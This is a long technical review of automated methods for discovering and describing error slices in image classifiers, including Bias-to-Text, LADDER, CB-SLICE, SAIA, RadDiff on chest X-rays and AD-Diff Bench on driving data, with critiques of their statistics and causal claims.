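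CLIP itself relies on backgrounds. Kim and colleagues found that CLIP, used as a classifier, reaches only 50.3% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 vision-language models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, and found that larger models don't reliably solve the problem. The choice of training data matters more. Models trained on curated datasets had worst-group accuracy up to 25% higher than models trained on unfiltered datasets of the same size.

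The scores also don't measure how many errors a trait accounts for. DRO raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 63% to 90%, but the score for "forest" hardly changed. The retrained classifier makes far fewer errors on waterbirds in forests, but forests are still overrepresented among the errors that remain.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and what they call subgroup accuracy, as evidence that the score reflects the severity of a bias. But they calculate subgroup accuracy by using the same CLIP similarities to separate the same correct and misclassified images. The subgroup accuracy for "bamboo", 0.29, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71 in VisDiff's terms, with the errors as the target set. The correlation therefore mainly shows that two ways of comparing the same similarities agree. An independent test would have people mark which images show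 bamboo and then measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

On ImageNet, where the flaws were unknown, Bias-to-Text found the keyword "flower" for images of ants that CLIP had classified as bees. It also found "bee" for images labelled as flies, but those labels were wrong and the images showed bees. A trait can thus be common among a model's apparent errors because the model is right, and only someone who looks at the images will notice. *ViG-Bias* (2024) tries to make the keywords more specific by directing the captioning model to the parts of the image that influenced the classifier.

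### Retraining with the discovered groups

Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to repair the classifiers. They used CLIP to assign each training image to a group, such as birds in a forest, and then used DRO to train a new classifier with these groups. The table compares the results with those of DRO using the datasets' true group labels.

| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
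|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| DRO, groups from keywords | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| DRO, true groups | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 43 points on CelebA and 28 on Waterbirds, and lowered average accuracy by about 2 points on CelebA and 5 on Waterbirds. The keyword groups gave slightly better results than the true ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the true labels contain errors, but the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

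This is good evidence that the keywords identify the right images, but weaker evidence that they describe those images correctly, because a false keyword can produce nearly the same groups. For example, if CLIP sorted the landbirds by their similarity to "seagull", it would probably still separate the ones by the sea from the ones in a forest, and retraining would still help.

### LADDER

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn captions into hypotheses, much as VisDiff does. It looks for traits that are common in the images the classifier gets right and missing from those it gets wrong. It first converts the classifier's internal representation of each image into CLIP's space. It then subtracts the average for misclassified images from the average for correctly classified ones and retrieves the 200 captions closest to the difference. GPT-4o reads these captions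 and proposes traits that the classifier may depend on, and sentences for testing each one.

To test a hypothesis, LADDER scores every image of the class by its similarity to these sentences and treats the low-scoring images as lacking the trait. If their error rate is at least 10% higher than that of the whole class, they count as an error slice. Like the check with DETR, this step measures accuracy with and without the trait. On Waterbirds, LADDER found that the classifier depended on boats and lakes, and also on whether the bird was flying, which the designers had not planted. The classifier was right on 97.3% of flying waterbirds but only 68.6% of the others. For chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, accuracy was about 98% with a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and 31% without one.

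These gaps may be too large, because LADDER uses the representation of the classifier under test to judge whether a trait is present. If that representation captures little of what is in an X-ray, the image may score low on any related sentence, including one about chest tubes. Some images would then count as lacking a tube only because the classifier failed on them. DETR doesn't have this problem because it has no connection to ResNet's predictions. Ghosh and colleagues also avoided it in a test that used ages from patient records, which found a 19.5-point gap in a mammogram classifier's accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients.

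LADDER also retrains the classifier's last layer, with one version for each hypothesis. This raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 62.2% to 88.9% on CelebA. DRO with true group labels reached 87.1% and 88.1% on the same tests. With captions from GPT-4o instead of the older BLIP model, LADDER reached 93.1% and 90.3%. These figures are difficult to compare with Bias-to-Text's because the two papers start from different baselines, with ordinary CelebA classifiers that differ by more than 14 points.

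### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Clusters of similar images don't always have anything in common that a person would recognise. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) cite descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana" as a typical problem with methods like Domino. HiBug2 instead describes the images before grouping them. A multimodal model first lists attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, and tags every image with them. HiBug2 can then calculate accuracy for any combination of tags, such as a small object in dim light. To keep the number of combinations manageable, it skips those with fewer than ten images and builds larger combinations only from the rest. Chen and colleagues report that this is 510 times as fast as a naive search.

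Researchers found about 500 error slices in CLIP's image classifications. Some of these may be due to chance, since slices can be as small as ten images. A model that is right 80% of the time on every kind of image will still get at least half the images wrong in about 33 of every 1,000 random sets of ten. Testing each slice on new images would remove most of the slices that are due to chance. HiBug2 does something similar when it predicts slices that are missing from the validation data, and the models' accuracy fell by up to 64.6% on some of these.

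Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that all these explanations come from outside models and so may have little to do with how the classifier works. They study concept bottleneck models, a type of classifier that first estimates whether named concepts are present, such as a bird's size or a lake in the background, and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. This makes it possible to override one concept and see how the prediction changes. If the model gives concept i a probability c_i, the expected change is

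(1 − c_i) · D(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + c_i · D(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ),

where ŷ is the original prediction and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE selects the concepts with the largest effect on misclassified images and clusters the errors by the model's estimates of those concepts. It then names each cluster by the concepts that do most to determine which images belong to it.

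The next table gives Precision@10. For each known slice, this is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster that belong to the slice. On CelebA, the task here is to recognise a person's sex, and the known slices are blond men and women with heavy make-up.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
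| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

CB-SLICE has two advantages in this comparison. It clusters only the errors, whereas Domino must also handle correctly classified images. On Waterbirds, its list of concepts also includes the background, so it only has to pick the right concept from the list. In a real audit, someone would have to think of the relevant concept beforehand and label images for it, which open-ended descriptions are meant to avoid.

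The method produces a more detailed account of the errors. Konforti and colleagues point out that the model still classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In one cluster of misclassified landbirds, the model had also misjudged the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and the figure is close to 100% for those in front of a lake. "Water" therefore correctly describes what these errors have in common but doesn't fully explain them.

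Two further studies move away from the standard test sets. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built a variant of Domino in which GPT-5 mini describes in five words what ten images from each cluster have in common. It detected defects added to photographs of dogs, such as blur and snow. With military vehicles, it grouped the images by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method could speed up human testing but isn't ready to replace it. *GH-ESD* (2025) covers models that locate objects within an image. It generates hypotheses about when these models fail, then checks statistically whether errors follow the proposed pattern.

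### What people conclude from a slice

Most of these evaluations test whether a method finds a known slice, but an auditor needs to reach a correct conclusion about an unknown one. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a model that recognises objects in everyday photographs. For each of five objects, including giraffes and broccoli, they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot and four random samples of misclassified images. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these slices, with 20 images per slice and the errors marked. For each slice, the students wrote a description of a group of images on which they thought the model did worse.

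This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice. To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues searched for other images that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They considered a hypothesis correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
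|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Even this evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of hypotheses suggests, because each student wrote 12 of them, so they aren't independent. The students saw Domino's clusters without its text descriptions, so the study doesn't show whether the descriptions would have helped or misled them.

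A slice that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the way these methods search for errors is responsible. Suppose a model recognises 80% of giraffes, whether or not they stand near trees. It will get 200 of 1,000 photographs of giraffes near trees wrong, and a method that looks for similar errors can easily fill a slice with them. Someone who sees that slice is likely to conclude, wrongly, that trees are a problem. VisDiff's ranker is less prone to this mistake because it scores each description on all the errors and all the correct answers.

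The students often disagreed, too. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30%, they wrote three different hypotheses. An automatic description hides this uncertainty because it gives only one reading of the images. Running the proposer several times and comparing its answers would reveal some of this uncertainty.

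### Testing for causes

Even a correct hypothesis in Johnson and colleagues' study shows only that the model does worse on a group of images. Showing that a trait causes the errors requires changing the trait and keeping everything else the same. Waterbirds comes close to such an experiment. Its creators chose the backgrounds independently of the individual birds, so if a model is less accurate on landbirds against water than against land, the difference is due to the background or to chance. The background can be a cause even if the model classifies most landbirds on water correctly, because a cause only has to make errors more frequent. CelebA doesn't allow the same conclusion, because blond men may also differ from blond women in hairstyle, lighting or make-up, and any of these could explain the errors.

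Overriding a concept, as CB-SLICE does, is also an experiment, but on the model's internal estimates. It can show that changing the estimate "medium size" changes the prediction, but not what in the picture led to that estimate. It works only for classifiers with this design.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that uses generative models to test what an image classifier relies on. A language model examines the images that the classifier scores highest for an object, proposes a trait the classifier may rely on, and tests the proposal by editing images or generating new ones. After reaching a conclusion, the agent runs a separate test on two sets of generated images, one with the trait and one without it. If the classifier's scores don't differ enough between the sets, the agent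 revises its hypothesis and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

SAIA found that YOLOv8, an object detector, gives pedestrians higher scores when there is a crosswalk, and that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom. Results from edited or generated images support a causal claim better than any comparison of existing photographs, but how much better depends on how the images were made. Removing a crosswalk while leaving the pedestrian untouched isolates the crosswalk's effect. Two generated sets may also differ in the size of the pedestrians or the camera angle, because a prompt that mentions a crosswalk tends to produce a different kind of street scene. A lower score is not necessarily an error, since the detector may still find the pedestrian.

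Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than the conclusions of agents that didn't check their own results. Li and colleagues also built ten models with two dependencies each. SAIA identified both traits in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either trait was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

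The same approach could settle the question about people in ImageNet photographs. The test would run ResNet-50 on each image before and after the person is edited out, with the labelled object left intact. Editing may itself affect the prediction, so a control set of edits should remove something else of about the same size. Only images whose result changes are informative. If removing the person corrected 60 errors and introduced 30 new ones, the improvement would be unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002). If the control edits produced the same numbers, however, the improvement would not be specific to people and might come from reducing clutter in the picture.

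## Chest X-rays: RadDiff and the audit of a race classifier

Most of the systems so far rely on models trained on photographs and captions from the web, and these models perform poorly on chest X-rays. When Shen, Zhang and colleagues ran VisDiff on 57 pairs of X-ray sets with known differences, its top descriptions scored 1.75% (one point out of 57). Even the best of all its candidates averaged only 29%, so a better ranker alone could not have raised the score above that. A general captioning model can recognise a chest X-ray, but every image in both sets is one, and the difference between the sets may be a thin catheter or a little fluid at the base of one lung.

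RadDiff keeps VisDiff's two stages but uses medical models and several rounds of proposals. Its developers used it to compare groups of patients and to audit a classifier that predicts a patient's race.

### A benchmark labelled from written reports

The 57 pairs form a benchmark called RadDiffBench. GPT-4o proposed 150 contrasts after reading sample reports from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection of X-rays and radiologists' reports that Bisht and colleagues also used to test CCDiff. Radiologists kept the 57 they considered clinically useful and rated 23 as easy, 21 as medium and 13 as hard. One easy pair contrasts an enlarged heart with a normal one, and one hard pair contrasts a displaced rib fracture with none.

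No existing classifier could sort X-rays by arbitrary descriptions, so Shen and colleagues sorted the reports instead. A keyword search found candidate reports for each contrast, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether each one fitted set A, set B or neither. Radiologists checked the result and found near-perfect accuracy, though the paper gives no figure. The paper reports about 600 images per set in one place and 614 per pair in another, so each set may hold only about 300.

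A radiology report can contain information that the X-ray does not. Radiologists compare a new X-ray with earlier ones, so some of the labels describe change. One hard pair contrasts stable consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) with worsening consolidation, but a single X-ray can't show whether anything got worse. An easy pair contrasts examinations that have one view with those that have a frontal and a side view, but a single image doesn't show how many views were taken. A system could solve such pairs only through visible differences that correlate with the labels, for example if worsening disease also tends to be more extensive.

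### The gain from each addition

Shen and colleagues changed VisDiff one step at a time, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano as the proposer's language model. Acc@N is the average of the best score among all the candidates.

| Version | Acc@1 | Points out of 57 | Acc@5 | Acc@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.75% | 1 | 3.5% | 29.0% |
| + medical captioner | 9.65% | 5.5 | 30.7% | 78.1% |
| + medical CLIP model as ranker | 28.95% | 16.5 | 57.9% | 78.1% |
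| + prompts written for radiology | 29.82% | 17 | 62.3% | 84.2% |
| + images beside the captions | 33.33% | 19 | 63.2% | 86.8% |
| + top ten candidates fed back | 45.61% | 26 | 65.8% | 86.0% |
| + zooming in on regions (full RadDiff) | 47.37% | 27 | 67.5% | 90.4% |

The medical captioner, CheXagent, mainly improved the proposals. The list now usually included a good answer, but the general CLIP model seldom ranked it first. Replacing that model with CheXzero, a CLIP-style model trained on X-rays and their reports, tripled Acc@1. Acc@N stayed the same, as expected when only the ranker changes.

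The radiology prompts added half a point. Next, giving the proposer grids of the X-rays along with the captions added two points. Dunlap and colleagues had instead tested a grid as a replacement for captions.

Feeding the best candidates back to the proposer raised accuracy by seven points. In each new round, the proposer is given the ten highest-ranked candidates with their scores and asked to improve on them. The scores are computed on the complete sets, so they reflect images outside the proposer's samples of 20. Accuracy levelled off after two or three rounds, probably because the candidates became repetitive. Shen and colleagues chose the number of rounds using the benchmark itself, so the measured gain is probably slightly too high.

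In the last step, the language model marks a rectangle around the area that best shows each leading candidate, and RadDiff crops the images to those areas for the next round. Zooming in this way raised the overall score by one point. Scores rose by 2.5 points on the easy pairs and 0.5 on the hard pairs, but fell by 2 on the medium pairs. The paper states that every component contributes substantially, but with only 57 pairs, the gains from zooming and from the prompts could easily be due to chance.

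The results for the 13 hard pairs are even less certain. The full system's 23% is three points out of 13. At Acc@5 it scored four points, while an earlier version that fed back five candidates and didn't zoom scored seven.

### Good candidates in the wrong order

The full system's Acc@N is 90% and its Acc@1 is 47%, so RadDiff often proposes a good answer without ranking it first. However, longer lists can also inflate Acc@N, because the judge, again GPT-4.1-nano, has more chances to credit a false description by mistake. Shen and colleagues' published lists have about 25 candidates. If the judge wrongly gave half credit to 5% of false descriptions, a list of 25 false ones would have a 72% chance of earning half a point, for an average score of 36%.

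Another test gives better evidence that ranking is the main obstacle. Shen and colleagues gave the proposer the radiologists' reports, which had determined each image's set, instead of CheXagent's captions. Acc@N reached 97%, but Acc@1 was only 38%, rising to 51% after they fed candidates back.

The RadDiff paper concludes that generated reports are already accurate enough for this task, because real reports scored only slightly higher than the full RadDiff, 51% against 47%. That holds for the benchmark as a whole, but on the hard pairs real reports scored 5.5 points against 3, and 8.5 against 4 at Acc@5.

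The wording of RadDiff's candidate descriptions may make them harder to rank. Many compare the two sets, such as "More cases with normal pulmonary vasculature in Group A", and CheXzero can't judge a comparison from a single X-ray. VisDiff's prompt rules out such comparisons. In one published example, set A shows pneumonia in the right middle lobe and set B shows no pneumonia, yet one of the top two descriptions wrongly says that signs of pneumonia are more frequent in group B. The ranker probably scored this description highly because it mentioned pneumonia, regardless of which group it named.

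In another example, the known answer is dense consolidation in the right upper lobe. After refinement, the first description listed is large consolidations in both lungs. The paper presents the refined descriptions as more anatomically specific, but this one identifies neither the side nor the lobe.

### Pneumonia: disease and treatment

Shen and colleagues then used RadDiff to look for features that distinguish the X-rays of pneumonia patients who died in hospital from those of patients who survived or died at least a year later. They grouped the patients by sex and ten age bands and drew equal numbers of deaths and survivors from each group, so differences in age or sex are unlikely to explain the result.

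The patients who died had more extensive opacities in both lungs, more fluid around the lungs and lower lung volumes. They also had more breathing tubes and catheters. The opacities, fluid and low lung volumes are signs of the disease or its complications, and the extent of the opacities agrees with earlier research on pneumonia deaths. The tubes and catheters are part of the treatment. A doctor inserts a breathing tube because the patient is already struggling to breathe, so its presence reflects the doctor's judgement of how ill the patient is.

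This matters because the stated purpose was to identify high-risk patients early. Matching on age and sex does not ensure that the two groups were equally ill when they were X-rayed. Comparing patients' first X-rays, taken before any tube was inserted, would be more useful for that purpose.

The paper also reports that devices matter less for deaths within 30 or 90 days, and that overinflated lungs become more common in the 90-day group. But the full list for the 90-day group uses patients who died in hospital as the reference set. Those patients had many devices, so one would expect fewer in the 90-day group. The list is also inconsistent, since it includes both smaller or absent fluid collections and more frequent fluid on both sides, and both more frequent widespread opacities and their absence.

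Repeated X-rays of the same patient are another problem for comparisons like this. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, used a test set from MIMIC-CXR with 44,636 images of 11,179 patients, about four per patient. To measure the effect of these repeats, they shuffled the race labels among patients in their chest X-ray data, so that the groups differed only by chance, and compared the groups' false positive rates, meaning how often a model reported a finding that wasn't there. Tests that treated every image as independent found a significant difference at the 0.05 level 52% of the time, compared with 5.2% for tests that resampled whole patients.

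VisDiff's t-test also treats images as independent, but a patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every day, with the same catheter visible in each. The test would therefore pass too many candidates on such data.

### COVID-19 and age

Shen and colleagues compared X-rays of COVID-19 patients over 60 with those of patients aged 40 or younger, matched by sex. The older patients' X-rays more often showed overinflated lungs, flattened diaphragms and signs of emphysema, while the younger patients' X-rays more often showed diffuse opacities and normal contours of the heart and central chest. Shen and colleagues interpret these differences as chronic damage in the older group and acute infection in the younger one.

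Emphysema is more common in older people whether or not they have COVID-19, so the comparison can't show how age changes the effects of COVID-19. That would require a second comparison, between older and younger patients without COVID-19. Only a larger difference among the infected patients would be evidence of an effect specific to COVID-19. The contrast between chronic and acute disease is also less clear in the descriptions than in the interpretation, because both lists mention fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema).

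Radiologists reviewed the findings from all of these applications and judged them meaningful and clinically consistent. This shows that the descriptions are plausible, but not how often each one is true.

### The race classifier

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists generally can't. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reported AUROCs of about 0.98 on MIMIC-CXR but could not isolate the features responsible. Shen and colleagues used RadDiff to look for them:

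1. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.
2. They selected X-rays that the classifier labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence.
3. They ran RadDiff on the two sets in both directions.

The descriptions of the White set mention large hiatal hernias (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), overinflated lungs and fluid around the lungs. They also give the positions of devices. One mentions Port-A-Caths (implanted ports for delivering drugs) with tips where a large vein enters the heart, and another mentions breathing tubes that end 3.5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian set emphasize normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs, while none of the top descriptions of the White set do.

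Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on procedures and context rather than anatomy, and that the emphasis on normal findings for Asian patients reflects underdiagnosis bias.

### Does the classifier rely on devices?

Selecting images by the classifier's predictions was sensible, because the sets then reflect how the classifier divides X-rays and not only how the patients differ. But as with other classifiers, a feature the selected images share may not be the one the classifier uses.

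The lists don't rule out anatomy either, since hernias and overinflated lungs are features of the body. CheXagent also writes in the style of a radiology report, which covers disease and devices but rarely body proportions or the distribution of grey levels. If the classifier relied on either of these last two, RadDiff would be unlikely to report it.

Devices may also be too rare to explain the classifier's accuracy. If a port were visible in 10% of the X-rays labelled White and 4% of those labelled Asian, even a perfect port detector would separate the sets with an AUROC of only 0.53. The paper doesn't report how often devices appear in each set, so we can't tell whether the real gap is larger.

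Gichoya and colleagues' experiments suggest that their own networks did not rely mainly on findings or devices. Predicting race from MIMIC-CXR's diagnostic labels alone gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.61, while the image-based network reached 0.91 to 0.95 even on X-rays labelled "no finding". In most cases one ninth of the image was enough to predict race, and other networks succeeded on images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. However, the AUROC was only 0.75 after training on data in which disease was equally common in each group. Disease may therefore contribute something, though balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training.

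*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) gives further evidence that the cues are spread across the image. It cites research that predicted race from the histogram of grey levels alone, which contains no information about shape. Sutariya and Petersen also trained a network to diagnose disease, then tested how well a second classifier could predict race from the network's internal features. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUROC was 0.623 for whole images, 0.593 for images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, and 0.566 for images with everything masked out except the lungs and a margin around them. On X-rays from the original hospital, neither cropping nor masking lowered the AUROC by more than 0.01.

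Shen and colleagues support their conclusion by citing a 2024 study by William Lotter on acquisition settings, meaning how the X-ray was taken. According to Sutariya and Petersen, technical factors such as the view position contributed strongly to race prediction. In a frontal X-ray, the beam usually passes from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back if the patient is in bed.

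Lotter's result supports a partly non-anatomical explanation. But none of the race descriptions that Shen and colleagues publish mentions the view, and the position of a breathing tube reflects treatment rather than how the X-ray was taken. RadDiff may therefore have missed one of the most important cues. The view is usually recorded with the image, so an auditor could test its effect directly by comparing X-rays with the same view. The view is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues still got accurate predictions from networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location.

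The race audit also lacks the matching used for pneumonia and COVID-19. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mean age in MIMIC-CXR is 66 for White patients and 63 for Asian patients. Hernias and overinflated lungs become more common with age, so even this small gap could contribute. The paper's sample contains only 1,881 Asian patients. If the classifier's 5,000 Asian X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, many patients must appear more than once, and a few patients whose images all show the same device could produce a description.

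The full list for the Asian set is also less consistent than the summary suggests. It includes pneumonia, large fluid collections and breathing tubes. The first description is a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), but the second is the absence of consolidation or pneumothorax. If CheXzero handles "no" as poorly as other CLIP models do, it would score the two phrases similarly.

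### Normal X-rays and underdiagnosis

Underdiagnosis means that a model labels an ill patient as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measure it as

P(model predicts "no finding" | the X-ray has a finding).

Showing underdiagnosis requires a model that makes diagnoses and a record of which patients are ill. A race classifier makes no diagnoses, so it can't underdiagnose anyone. RadDiff found that X-rays labelled Asian look more normal, and this may simply be true of the selected images. In Glocker and colleagues' data from MIMIC-CXR, 31% of Asian patients' X-rays have no finding, compared with 29% for White patients and 38% for Black patients. The gap of two percentage points between Asian and White patients is small, but selecting only confident predictions could have enlarged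 it.

The known disparities also do not clearly match RadDiff's result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR among female, young, Black, Hispanic and Medicaid-insured patients, and these groups do not include Asian patients.

CheXzero, the model RadDiff uses as its ranker, could also produce such a pattern. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero as a diagnostic model and found that it wrongly labels Black, female and younger patients as healthy more often than other patients. When CheXzero ranks "normal lungs" highly for one group, the cause may therefore be its own bias rather than the X-rays or the classifier under audit. This is a particular concern for RadDiff's comparison of White and Black patients, which followed the same pattern as the White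 and Asian comparison, according to the RadDiff paper.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured racial differences in diagnosis directly. They tested 117 models, one for each combination of nine image encoders and 13 findings, on X-rays from two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUROC for distinguishing X-rays with the finding from those without it differed significantly between race groups. The groups in MIMIC-CXR are small enough that AUROC differences of up to about 0.08 could have gone undetected. False positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models in MIMIC-CXR, with a median gap of 12 percentage points, and in 54 models in the other hospital, with a median gap of 6 percentage points.

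Both results can be true because a model uses the same threshold for everyone. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. The median sensitivity, the share of real findings that a model detects, was 50% and 70%. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance d between X-rays with and without a finding is

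d = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate), and AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives d = 1.13 and an AUROC of 0.79 for Hispanic patients, and d = 1.11 and an AUROC of 0.78 for White patients. The models thus separate ill from healthy about equally well in both groups, but the White patients' scores are about half a standard deviation higher, so more of them pass the threshold. The rates are medians over many models, so the calculation is only approximate.

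White patients had the highest false positive rate in 75 of the 117 diagnostic models on MIMIC-CXR, so these models tend to report more abnormalities for them. RadDiff's descriptions resemble this pattern but can't establish it, because they don't separate correct diagnoses from false ones. The remedy may have little to do with race recognition. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model, and report that Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

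A diagnostic model's ability to recognise race may not cause such gaps, because, as Glocker and colleagues point out, its internal features can contain information about race that its diagnosis doesn't use. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this by measuring whether models that encode a sensitive attribute more strongly also treat the groups less equally. Sutariya and Petersen's figures allow a rough version of this test. On X-rays from the other hospital, masking reduced the encoding of race the most, but the average gap in diagnostic AUROC between race groups stayed at about 0.08. Cropping reduced the encoding less, yet the gap fell to 0.07.

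## Driving data: rare differences and the Singapore and Boston comparison

A photograph from a car's camera can show dozens of people and vehicles, and a caption of the whole scene leaves most of them out. Differences between whole scenes, such as Truetsch and colleagues' example of "3 more people with red shirts", are also hard to combine over thousands of images. They therefore adapted VisDiff to compare objects instead of scenes.

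### Cropping the objects

The user chooses a class of object, such as pedestrians. The dataset's annotations or an object detector locate every object in the class, and the system keeps one image of each tracked object. It crops each image to an area 50% larger than the annotated box, because some differences only make sense with some of the surroundings. It also draws a red box around the object so that the models can find it in a crowd. The user then sorts the crops into two sets by place, date or other metadata, and a proposer and ranker compare the sets as in VisDiff.

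Each description now applies to one object, so the ranker can score objects individually, and a user can look up the pedestrians that best fit a description. However, the comparison no longer captures differences between whole scenes, such as the number of pedestrians in a street or the layout of a junction. It also depends on the detector. The detector will usually recognize an ambulance as a vehicle and give it its own crop, but a kind of obstacle it has never learned will be missing from both sets.

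### AD-Diff Bench

VisDiffBench contains few road scenes, so Truetsch and colleagues built AD-Diff Bench, a benchmark of 320 pairs of image sets. Both sets in a pair show the same category of object. The pairs come in three groups, called splits.

| Split | Pairs | Images per set | Source | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scraped | 180 | 100 | Bing image search | Search query |
| Annotation-filtered | 60 | 10 to 8,000 | Crops from three driving datasets | Existing labels |
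| CLIP-filtered | 80 | 100 | The same crops | Similarity to a keyword |

The three driving datasets are KITTI, nuImages and the Waymo Open Dataset. Crops from these datasets are often small, blurred or underexposed, while the web images are sharper and more varied. The researchers also removed web pairs with a second prominent difference, which makes the web split cleaner than most real comparisons. The annotation-filtered sets are the cleanest, but some of their differences are hard even for people to see, such as whether a car is parked or has stopped with its driver inside.

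For the CLIP-filtered split, OpenCLIP picked the 100 crops most similar to a keyword, and the reference set is a random sample of the same category. This favors any system that ranks with a similar model. The target images were chosen because their vectors are close to the keyword's, so the keyword will tend to get a high AUROC even where it doesn't describe them. The researchers discarded sets with too many wrong matches, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

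All the models have open weights, so a company can run them without sending its recordings to anyone else. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B proposes the descriptions, and SigLIP 2 ranks them. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had 80.3% agreement with human scores on VisDiffBench, but it may agree with people less often on fine distinctions, such as whether a car is parked or stopped.

### One stage or two

Truetsch and colleagues compared three proposers, using VisDiff's three rounds of 20 images per set. They also tested a single-pass method, in which Qwen3-VL receives 100 images from each set at once, then proposes and ranks the differences. The scores are averages over three runs.

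| Method | Web, Acc@1 | Web, Acc@5 | Annotated, Acc@1 | Annotated, Acc@5 | CLIP-filtered, Acc@1 | CLIP-filtered, Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, then ranker | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Captions, then ranker | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Averaged image vectors, then ranker | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Single pass | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

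The image-based and caption-based proposers perform about equally well. Captions lead by 0.04 on the annotated crops, only about two and a half points out of 60, and images lead by 0.03 on the web pairs. Truetsch and colleagues prefer images because modern models accept many of them without a grid, so the captioning step is no longer necessary.

The single pass does worse than either. Truetsch and colleagues argue that a model can't rank differences correctly from the small sample it receives, because the web and CLIP-filtered sets contain more images that don't fit their labels. But the sets in those two splits contain exactly 100 images each, so the single pass receives all of them. It has to work from a sample only in the annotated split, where sets can hold up to 8,000 images, and its Acc@1 there is closest to that of the two-stage method. The model must therefore have trouble using the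 images it receives.

The single pass also seems to fail differently on the two splits. On the web pairs, it trails the image-based proposer by 0.09 at Acc@1 but only 0.03 at Acc@5, so it usually finds the right difference but ranks it too low. On the CLIP-filtered pairs, it trails by 0.15 at Acc@1 and 0.18 at Acc@5. Some of that gap may come from the advantage the keyword filter gives the SigLIP 2 ranker.

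A single pass is still much faster on a large dataset because it skips most of the images. Truetsch and colleagues suggest it for generating ideas quickly.

### How well models use many images

Other tests from 2026 also found that models make poor use of many images. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used questions that can only be answered by combining several images, and greyed out all but one image at a time to see what a model would answer from each image alone. For three open models, between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers to the full question matched one of these single-image answers, compared with about half for randomly chosen wrong options. A model that does this could report a striking feature of one crop as a feature of the whole set.

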